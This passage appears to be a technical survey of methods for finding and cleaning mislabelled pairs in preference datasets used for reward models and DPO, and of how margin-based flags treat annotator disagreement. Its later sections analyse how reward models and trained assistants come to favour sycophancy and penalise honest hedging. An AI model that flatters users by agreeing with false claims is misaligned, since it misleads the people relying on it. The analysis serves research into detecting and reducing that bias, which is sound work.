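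The broadest test of this kind is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li published in September 2025. It compares 13 cleaning methods:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the researchers remove or reverse the labels it disagrees with (two methods).
- Eight models trained on the dataset itself supply an average margin, and the researchers remove or reverse the lowest part (two methods).
- Six public reward models vote, with either a unanimous or a majority rule, and the researchers remove or reverse the marked pairs (four methods).
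- A tagging model labels each prompt's content, and the researchers keep about 6,000 prompts with the most tags or the most varied ones (two methods).
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict each response, and the researchers filter on the chosen response, or remove or reverse pairs according to the gap between the two responses (three methods).

Yeh and Li applied these methods to Anthropic's data (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996 pairs about harmful requests) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses for one epoch, then trained it for another epoch using DPO with β = 0.1. A separate reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored the resulting model's answers. GPT-4o also compared its answers on 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the original data.

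These are the average rewards for ten of the fourteen conditions:

| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Lowest margins removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest margins reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, removed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, reversed | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
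| Majority vote, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most varied prompts kept | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the comparisons with the lowest margins helped on Anthropic's data, made almost no difference on HelpSteer2 and made results worse on UltraFeedback. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of each dataset and reported the best-performing share. The average reward was higher than with no cleaning in only six of the 16 combinations of dataset and share.

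On UltraFeedback, GPT-4o judged that the model trained without the lowest-margin pairs won or tied 68% of its comparisons, although the model's average reward had fallen. But ties count as successes here, so two equally good models would both score above 50%.

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee voted against gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. It also raised the reward in 30 of 32 cases across eight other training algorithms, including DPO, and in 11 of 16 cases across four other base models.

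On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models voted against lowered the reward by about 3 points, while removing those that a majority voted against raised it by about 2, the best result in the table. The majority-flagged set contains all the unanimously flagged pairs plus some less suspect ones, so these results are hard to explain if the reward tracks label accuracy. Scores from two other reward models show the same pattern, so a quirk of the main scorer isn't the cause. Chance differences between training runs might be, since Yeh and Li report several scorers but not repeated runs.

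### Why removal usually won

Five of the methods for finding bad pairs were tested with both removal and reversal, giving 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal produced the higher average reward in 16 of them. Low precision would produce this result, as in the arithmetic above. Reversal also changes the fine-tuning stage before DPO, because the model then learns to imitate the response the annotator rejected.

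Many of the marked pairs had problems that changing the label could not fix. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the marked pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, and some of the labels were correct. Reversing the label on such a pair either achieves nothing or makes a correct label wrong, while removing the pair gets rid of the bad prompt.

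This may also be why choosing varied prompts did so well. That method doesn't use the labels, but on all four datasets it gave a higher average reward than removing the comparisons with the lowest margins. An improvement after cleaning could therefore come from better prompts, even if the share of wrong labels hasn't changed.

Reversing labels can work with better evidence that they are wrong. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels in their discarded data and added those pairs back, their reward models improved at every stage. The largest released model trained this way averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without the reversed pairs. In the earlier stages of this work, people, or language-model judges guided by human-verified examples, had preferred the rejected response in these pairs, so presumably well over half of the reversals were right.

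Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark's main limitation is its lack of true labels, which prevents it from measuring any method's recall or false positives. They suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels.

### When the flag and the scorer share tastes

Suppose a reward model favors long answers. A practiced cook chose two-sentence instructions for poaching an egg over a twelve-step version, but the model scores the twelve-step version higher. The pair therefore has a negative margin, and the researcher removes it. After many such removals, the data favors length more strongly, and a model trained on it writes longer answers. If the judge and the final scorer also favor long answers, the judge's labels will match the flags and the scorer will give the new model a higher score. The flag then passes both tests even though the cook's label was correct.

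*RLTHF* (2025) comes close to this circularity in its evaluation. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that it gave a negative margin, which was 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a summarization dataset. They used the resulting labels as ground truth in all their experiments. A model trained with DPO on these labels scored 55.7 on Anthropic's data and 60.2 on the summaries, compared with 51.0 and 59.4 for one trained on the original labels. The researchers inferred that they had corrected more labels than they had spoiled, but the gain could also come from making the data agree with its own majority pattern.

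Changing the judge can show how much of a gain depends on the judge's preferences. When a reward model judged the 7-billion-parameter version of PLC-DPO on the 80 Vicuna questions, it beat ordinary DPO 76.9% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, Cho and colleagues found a win rate of 61.3%, which cut PLC-DPO's lead over an even split by more than half.

PrefCleanBench used a scorer that was not on the voting committee, which helps, but separate models can still score responses similarly. Yeh and Li picked their committee from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a test of reward models. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on that leaderboard shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. PrefCleanBench's two extra scorers both confirmed the benefit of removing the comparisons with the lowest margins from Anthropic's data, but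 on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 both scored the cleaned version below the original.

Tests with checkable answers avoid much of this problem. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored pairs from five public datasets with an outside reward model and removed those whose rejected response scored higher. This removed 20% to 30% of the pairs in four of the datasets. They trained two models on each dataset with DPO and tested them on 14 benchmarks, including mathematics problems and programming tasks. The average score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for both models on all five datasets.

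The same rule did less well on a mixture of the datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture filtered only by the reward model averaged 51.7, below the 54.0 for the best single unfiltered dataset. Selecting for prompt quality and balancing the tasks as well raised the mixture's average to 56.0, and removing the reward filter from that recipe lowered it to 52.9. So the filter seems to contribute something beyond shared taste. But the benchmarks can't measure how many of the removed labels were wrong, and they mostly test knowledge and skill, not tone or flattery.

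### An audit by margin band

Measuring a flag's accuracy on natural errors requires people to relabel pairs that it marked and pairs that it didn't. Suppose a researcher sorts 10,000 pairs by margin into five bands of 2,000, flags the lowest band, and has people relabel 200 random pairs from each:

| Margin band | Wrong labels in the sample of 200 | Estimated wrong labels in the band |
|---|---|---|
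| Lowest (flagged) | 120 | 1,200 |
| Second | 40 | 400 |
| Middle | 20 | 200 |
| Fourth | 12 | 120 |
| Highest | 8 | 80 |

Relabeling only the flagged band would show a precision of 60% but would not measure recall. The other four bands contain an estimated 800 wrong labels, so the flag catches 1,200 of 2,000, a recall of 60%. With samples of this size, the margin of error on both figures is about 6 or 7 percentage points. The whole audit requires relabeling 1,000 pairs.

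The checkers shouldn't see the original label or the margin. Besides "right" and "wrong," they need options for ties, useless prompts and differences in taste, because grouping these cases with flipped labels would hide what the flag is finding. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), which looks for bad transcriptions of handwriting, similarly separates real errors from valid but hard samples. On one test set, it also counts the errors that its detector missed. The strictest cutoffs had high precision but caught fewer than 30% of the errors, which checking only the flagged samples would not have revealed.

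Audits in other fields also show why the results may not transfer. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models to decide which translations of sentences into formal logic people should recheck. The method relies on the models rarely rejecting a correct translation, which the paper advises testing on a small calibration set for every new dataset or model. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, found errors so frequent and systematic that a model trained on the labels learned the errors as the rule and gave the wrong labels high confidence. The paper concludes that only human review can establish the error rate in such data.

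The closest resource for preference data is probably the human-verified set that Liu and colleagues built, but they used it to guide labeling and choose reward models, not to measure a flag's recall. Nobody seems to have published an audit of a large preference dataset by margin band.

The checkers will make mistakes too, and these matter most in the clean bands. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for human checks of model answers that works equally well for labels. Let θ be the true share of correct labels, s the chance that a checker accepts a correct label, and α the chance that a checker accepts a wrong one. The share that checkers accept is

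r = sθ + α(1 − θ), so θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

If s is 90% and α is 10%, checkers reject about 13% of the labels in the highest band, where only 4% are wrong. Over all five bands, they report about 2,600 wrong labels instead of 2,000, and the flag's recall appears to be 45% instead of 60%. A researcher who knows s and α can recover the true figures with the formula. Researchers can estimate both values by including pairs with provable answers, such as arithmetic, although checkers are probably more reliable on those than on open questions.

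## Whether flagged pairs are the ones annotators disagree about

People often take a low margin to mean that annotators disagree about the pair, partly because the Bradley-Terry formula gives a margin of zero when half of people prefer each response. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* bases its simulated noise on this idea and calls that kind of noise more realistic. Testing the idea requires several people's labels for the same pair, which most preference datasets don't have.

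### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes. They could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both responses from 1 to 5, and the difference between a person's two ratings served as that person's preference.

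Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause.

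| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on gold and silver necklaces as gifts | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
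| Two kinds of refusal | A correction of the user or an apology with a correction | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to describe physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance or refusal | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Arithmetic typed in a garbled way | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | A false statement about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

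More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or take less seriously than others do. It doesn't count labeling errors. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied.

### Small margins don't find the divided pairs

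Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and scored 500 held-out pairs. To find pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, they used the absolute reward margin, expecting it to be small for those pairs.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a rule ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more suspect than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a rule treats smaller margins as more suspect, two diverging pairs have margins of size 0.3 and 2.0, and three agreed pairs have margins of size 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5. The diverging pair has the smaller margin in four of the six possible match-ups, so the AUROC is 0.67.

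| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.49 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.40 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Rating prediction, majority labels | – | 0.49 |
| Rating prediction, all labels | – | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, older training method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.62 | 0.58 |
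| Distribution over the five ratings | – | 0.65 |

None of the models that give a single score (the first six rows) did better than chance. If 11% of the MultiPref test pairs were strongly diverging, as in the full dataset, these figures have a standard error of about 0.04, so most of them are indistinguishable from 0.5. Nemotron's 0.40 is low enough to suggest that its margins were somewhat larger on divided pairs.

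Margins were smaller for ties than for pairs with an agreed winner. The Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79% when people agreed on a winner and 66% when most called a tie. On HelpSteer2, the gap between the two responses' scores from the rating model trained on majority labels was 1.57 points when people agreed, 0.86 for ties, 1.22 when they diverged and 1.34 when they diverged strongly.

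Asking a language model to judge the pairs doesn't reveal which ones annotators disagree about either. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed.

Similarity in model quality also fails to predict where experts and crowdworkers disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the two groups' majorities in MultiPref and finds that they name opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven. On a broader measure of disagreement, the majorities diverged in 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51% of those between the most unequal ones.

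In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge agrees with a person's choice more often when the judge's margin is large. This shows that the judge is more often right, or at least more conventional, when it is confident. A small margin is commonly read as a sign that people disagree about the pair. The result doesn't establish that, because the judge could be guessing about a pair on which every person would choose the same way.

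Annotators' own reports of how strongly they prefer one response are more informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) withholds one annotator's judgment at a time in the HelpSteer3 dataset, using only pairs on which the remaining annotators agree. The stronger the remaining annotators' stated preferences, the more often the withheld judgment favors the same response.

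### Why a model is confident about a divided pair

Part of the explanation is majority voting. Suppose 75% of people prefer the twelve-step instructions for poaching an egg, and the other 25%, who are practiced cooks, prefer the two-sentence version. The correct margin in favor of the long answer is 1.1. If five people judge each pair like this and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote, and the long answer wins about 90% of the time. A model trained to match this frequency gives the long answer a margin of 2.2.

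Training on every individual label should bring the margin back to 1.1. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment it did shrink the margins, but not selectively, and a model has to shrink the margins of divided pairs more than the others to rank them as more suspect. On MultiPref, the average probability fell from 79% to 67% for agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% for ties, and the AUROC didn't improve.

How much annotators agree on which response is better is separate from how much better it is. Features that divide people may also be easy for reward models to detect. A 300-word difference in length or a flat refusal is obvious, and if most people lean one way on it, the model will give it a lot of weight. On the other hand, if four annotators all find one response slightly better, they agree fully about a pair that deserves only a modest margin.

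### Undecided, or opposed to the label

The AUROC test used the absolute margin, which shows how close the model's scores for the two responses are. Most flags for wrong labels use the signed margin, which shows whether the model ranks the responses in the opposite order from the label.

Suppose three beginners and one cook each label the egg pair, and the dataset keeps all four labels. The model trained on majority votes gives the long answer a margin of 2.2. The absolute margin is 2.2 for all four labels, so a search for undecided pairs skips them. The signed margin is 2.2 for the beginners' labels and −2.2 for the cook's. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, the formula gives the cook's label a 49% probability of being flipped, although the cook chose it deliberately. Even at the correct margin of −1.1, the probability would be 25%.

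Flagging pairs with negative margins finds cases where an annotator sincerely disagrees with a large majority. It tends to miss pairs on which annotators split evenly, because a well-trained model's margins on those pairs are near zero.

This kind of dissent is common enough to matter. On each diverging pair in MultiPref, at least one in four annotators disagrees with another's choice, so at least 10% of the dataset's labels are in the minority or on one side of a tie. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the lowest-margin labels in such a dataset come from sincere dissenters.

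Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability can extend the problem to a person's other labels. When Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to MultiPref's 227 annotators, it rated most as reliable and gave less weight to the labels of a sizable minority. The resulting models did better on AlpacaEval 2, but this doesn't show whether that minority was careless or just had unusual tastes. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers would get a low reliability score, and their correct labels on arithmetic would lose weight too.

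### Minority margins get worse during training

Yao, Cai and colleagues observed this in *No Preference Left Behind* (December 2024). They generated conversations about global issues using survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, then trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, with DPO. During training, the margin rose on test pairs whose chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it stayed negative and kept falling on pairs whose chosen response expressed the least common one.

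This is what the loss function should produce. Suppose a share p of the labels on a pair favor response A, and m is A's margin. Labels for A push m up with strength σ(−m), and labels for B push it down with strength σ(m). The net push is

pσ(−m) − (1 − p)σ(m) = p − σ(m)

The margin m therefore settles where σ(m) = p. If p is 75%, the margin starts at zero and rises to 1.1 for the majority labels while falling to −1.1 for the minority labels. The minority labels look like flipped labels throughout training, and in dataset cartography they would move toward the hard-to-learn region.

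Yao and colleagues proposed Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) as a remedy. The model learns to predict opinions at the frequencies found in the survey, then learns which response suits the predicted opinion. Labels from people who oppose imports and people who favor them no longer conflict, because they apply to different predicted opinions. GDPO brought the models' opinions closer to the survey's distribution, whereas DPO moved them further away. The method requires knowing which opinion each response expresses.

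More recent work also suggests that tools for removing noise don't solve the problem of annotator disagreement. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains reward models for simulated control tasks on a fixed number of comparisons from 10 to 100 annotators with differing preferences. As the number of annotators grew, performance fell noticeably for one of the methods tested, which has a filter designed for corrupted labels. It held steady for PrefMoE's own method, which sends comparisons to different specialized parts of the model.

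In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward functions so that the fraction scoring one response above another matches the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If a quarter of people prefer the short egg recipe, a quarter of the functions should score it higher. In an ordinary ensemble, all the members are trained to predict the same average preference. A flag based on the calibrated set could spare the cook's label because some of the functions would agree with it, while almost none should favor a wrong answer to a percentage question.

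### Reward models that predict a distribution

The models in the last three rows of the AUROC table give each response a distribution of rewards. In the mean-and-variance version, response A's reward follows a bell curve with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. Zhang and colleagues predict a label from the difference between two responses' rewards. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant preference.

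These cutoffs let the model distinguish a tie from a pair that people disagree about, even when the average difference is zero for both. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a margin of zero.

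Training has to use information about ties and the strength of preferences. The older method in the table ignores both, and it did worse at finding divided pairs and predicting choices. The new method matched ordinary reward models at predicting choices, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref. The best detector predicts how many people will give each rating from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if both extremes are likely.

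At an AUROC of 0.65, the detector still ranks about a third of the match-ups wrongly. The newest model of this kind doesn't seem much better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible rewards for one response using a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples step by step. The samples can form several clusters, which a single bell curve can't represent. On HelpSteer2, they formed several clusters for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at most a point apart, 55.5% of those with a wider range, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings.

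The trend is in the right direction, but more than a third of the responses that people largely agreed on also got separate clusters. Separate clusters would have an AUROC of about 0.63 as a yes-or-no flag for telling the first group from the last. This test concerns single responses, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that predict the variance of people's ratings. Their predictions rise with the real variance but bunch in the middle, so they separate moderate from high disagreement poorly.

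### What one label per pair can't reveal

Better models can't fully make up for missing labels. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only what share of people pick each response. If the choices on a pair split evenly, people may have stable but opposite preferences, may all be answering erratically, or may all consider the pair a tie and have to pick at random. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using such choices alone, however many they collect.

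Two changes to data collection can separate lasting disagreement, ties and erratic answers. The first is to ask the same person twice. On a comparison about eggs that divides people evenly, two people disagree half the time, but one person asked again gives the same answer. With the names "Ash" and "Smoke," two people disagree about half the time, and one person asked again changes their answer about as often. The gap between these two rates therefore measures lasting disagreement. The second change is to let people decline to choose, which separates ties from erratic answers.

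Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data with 512 ordinary labels per pair, far more than any real preference dataset has. When a pair has only a few labels, even knowing how people voted may not show whether they really disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post.

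Yeh and colleagues read pairs from Anthropic's data to look for the causes, and found six sources of unreliable feedback. The table gives each source's share among pairs on which their own annotators disagreed, and among pairs where the annotators agreed that both responses were bad. Yeh and colleagues did not measure what is in the last column, which is inferred from how margins work.

| Source | Example | Disagreed | Both bad | Likely signed margin |
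|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling mistake | User wants date ideas besides board games; chosen response offers more board games | 2% | 0% | Strongly negative |
| Subjective question | Legoland or craft beer in San Diego | 28% | 0% | Near zero, or set by style |
| Different criteria | Asking about the user's needs or recommending an e-book reader at once | 29% | 25% | Negative for the less common criterion |
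| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people in a new city | 37% | 0% | Near zero |
| Both responses harmful | Two sets of tips for robbing a neighbor | 0% | 39% | Near zero, or set by style |
| Both wrong or irrelevant | Two failures to understand a joke | 4% | 36% | Near zero, or set by style |

A margin flag is suited to the first source. It can also flag labels from the third, but those labels are sincere. It can't reliably detect the last two, because the difference between two scores doesn't show whether both responses are bad. A separate check for harmful or false content would work better for those.

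When a label is clearly wrong, new annotators will usually agree that the rejected response is better, so the pair won't be among those they disagree about. The 2% figure therefore doesn't mean that only 2% of Anthropic's labels are mistakes, and disagreement between annotators is a poor way to look for flipped labels.

### Minority labels or one policy

Some evidence suggests that keeping dissenting labels improves a model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated responses to prompts related to gender. Raters gave different scores to the same response in 85% of cases, and some of the differences were between groups. Men, for example, rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Training on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity by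 about 53% more than training on majority votes.

This result may partly reflect the amount of data, because each response had about three ratings and keeping them all gave the models roughly three times as many examples. The result still counts against the assumption that dissent is mostly noise that a developer should remove.

The case for a single policy is strongest for refusals. An assistant can't both explain something and refuse to explain it, and users may reasonably want to know which it will do. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants the model to refuse whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe. Ali and colleagues point out that fixed principles like this are meant to provide consistency but can impose a narrow set of values.

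Even a developer who wants one policy shouldn't rely on margins to enforce it. Suppose three annotators prefer complying with a request, and a fourth prefers refusing because the request seems dangerous. Under a cautious policy, the fourth label is correct, but a model trained on majority votes would contradict it. Language-model judges also tend to favor compliance. On MultiPref pairs where people were divided between compliance and refusal, the judge favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer with a refusal policy would do better to relabel these pairs to match the policy, whatever their margins.

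Differing preferences about length and format leave less need to choose between annotators, because an assistant that knows who is asking can give the cook two sentences and the beginner twelve steps. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for serving people with different preferences, notes that no training method can recover options that nobody offered to the annotators or correct for unrepresentative feedback. Deleting the cook's labels as errors makes the remaining feedback less representative.

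## Why a consistent bias escapes the flags

The cook's label for the two-sentence recipe gets a low margin because most labels on similar pairs point the other way. An accurate label has the same problem when most of the labels around it share a bias. The argument has four steps:

1. A reward model learns whatever the labels favor on balance.
2. Pairs whose labels express that tendency therefore get positive margins, and their loss falls early in training.
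3. Flags mark pairs with low margins and pairs that the model fits late.
4. So the flags pass the biased pairs and mark the ones that resist the bias.

Positive margins and early fitting follow from the loss function, while the flags are defined by negative margins and late fitting. The claim that real reward models learn the biases in their labels, however, needs evidence.

### A thousand pairs about false claims

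Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs like the one about the Great Wall. In each, the user states something false. One response agrees, and the other corrects the user in the same style and at the same length. Annotators chose the agreeing response in 700 pairs and the correct one in 300.

Agreement is the only thing that separates the responses, so the reward model has one number to learn, the score advantage w that it gives to agreeing. Its total loss is

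−700 log σ(w) − 300 log σ(−w)

This is lowest when σ(w) = 0.7, which gives w = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

| Label favors | Pairs | Margin | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing response | 700 | 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 |
| Correct response | 300 | −0.85 | 30% | 1.20 |

A flag for negative margins marks all 300 correct labels and none of the sycophantic ones, meaning those that reward agreement with a false claim. An ensemble doesn't help. If researchers resample the 1,000 pairs for each member, w varies by only about 0.07, so the members vote unanimously against the correct labels. Acting on the flags then strengthens the bias:

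| Treatment | Labels for agreement | Labels for the correct response | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 0.85 |
| Remove the lowest 20% | 700 | 100 | 1.95 |
| Reverse the lowest 20% | 900 | 100 | 2.20 |
| Remove all negative margins | 700 | 0 | No upper limit |
| Reverse all negative margins | 1,000 | 0 | No upper limit |

If 300 labels instead favor agreement and 700 favor the correct response, the fitted w becomes −0.85, and the same flag marks exactly the 300 sycophantic labels. Removing them leaves only correct labels. With 500 of each, w is zero and the margins don't distinguish the two groups.

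So a margin flag can find a harmful pattern only if it is in the minority among comparable pairs. Its share of the whole dataset doesn't matter. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the 700 sycophantic labels would make up 0.7% of the data, and the flag would still miss them.

A bias can also create a majority by changing only a few labels. Suppose 1,000 pairs have equally good responses, and unbiased annotators would choose the response with some irrelevant feature in 500 of them. If a bias toward that feature changes 100 labels, the split becomes 600 to 400. The model learns an advantage of 0.41 for the feature, and the flag marks the 400 labels that go against it but none of the 100 that the bias changed.

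What a reward model can detect determines which pairs it treats as comparable. If we add 2,000 pairs in which the user expresses no opinion and 90% of the labels favor the correct answer, a model that can tell when a response agrees with the user fits both groups. It gives correctness an advantage of 2.20 and agreement an advantage of 3.04, so agreeing with the user still scores 0.85 higher than correcting them, and the flags on the original 1,000 pairs don't change. A cruder model that can't detect agreement can only compare right answers with wrong ones across all 3,000 pairs. The labels favor the right answer in 2,100 of them, so this model learns an advantage of 0.85 for correctness and flags all 700 sycophantic labels, which the more capable model misses.

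### From biased labels to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues analyze the case without the simplification that every agreeing response is equally attractive. For a prompt with a false claim, they average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing response over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. They prove that this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses, given unlimited data and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The gap is 0.85 in the example above.

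The gap can be smaller if the formula fits people's preferences only approximately. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's estimates are off by 5 percentage points on average, the theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.85 − 0.05/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.29.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses are ordinary and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are absurd flattery and win only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 56% of the comparisons, but its average reward is 0.10 lower than the correction's because the flattery scores so badly. Pairs are flagged separately, so the labels that favor ordinary agreement would still pass.

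The paper's other main result concerns the language model that developers then train on this reward. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let β be the cost of drifting from the starting model, as in the DPO formula. Then

change in the rate of agreement = covariance of A and e^(r/β) / mean of e^(r/β)

with both terms calculated over the starting model's responses. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.85 higher than every correction:

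| β | Rate of agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% |

Only 70% of the labels favored agreement, but the trained model agrees almost every time when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is low. If the starting model never agreed with the claim, training would have no agreement to amplify.

The average reward can mislead here too. In the flattery example, agreeing responses score lower on average, so very gentle training slightly reduces agreement. But with β at 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 44%, because training shifts probability toward the highest-scoring responses, which are the ordinary agreeing ones.

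These theorems assume a reward model with unlimited data and perfect optimization, so Shapira and colleagues also measured real reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three public reward models (0.4 to 7 billion parameters) that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

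Each of the three reward models gave the supportive responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. A flag built on one of these models would probably catch many sycophantic labels on the other prompts. Some of the apparent bias toward agreement may be a preference for an encouraging tone, since the two instructions also changed the style of the responses and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment.

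The scores predicted sycophancy when Shapira and colleagues had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where supportive responses had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

### Labels made under written rules

Giving AI labelers explicit instructions may not prevent the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three open models rank responses using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. Each model also scored the responses on 89 specific behaviors. The researchers then fitted a reward that is a weighted sum of those scores, so the weights show how much the rankings rewarded each behavior.

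The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. All three had the same written rules, which discourage sycophancy, but Gemma's rankings favored it. Other things being equal, a ranking that prefers the more sycophantic response would have a higher margin under Gemma's fitted reward and a lower one under GPT-OSS's.

The weights are imperfect measures of bias because each one describes the effect of a behavior with the other 88 held fixed, and because the same model did both the ranking and scoring. But they show a tendency that no list of suspicious pairs would contain, and researchers can change them. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty on sycophancy and trained on the responses that the new reward selected, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This also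 held for arguments, although the training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions.

### Scoring the pairs with an outside model

An outside reward model helps only if it doesn't share the dataset's bias, and such models are hard to find. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and found persistent biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

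All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this kind of hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them by an average of 22.6%. A flag based on these models would therefore tend to mark labels from annotators who rewarded honest uncertainty.

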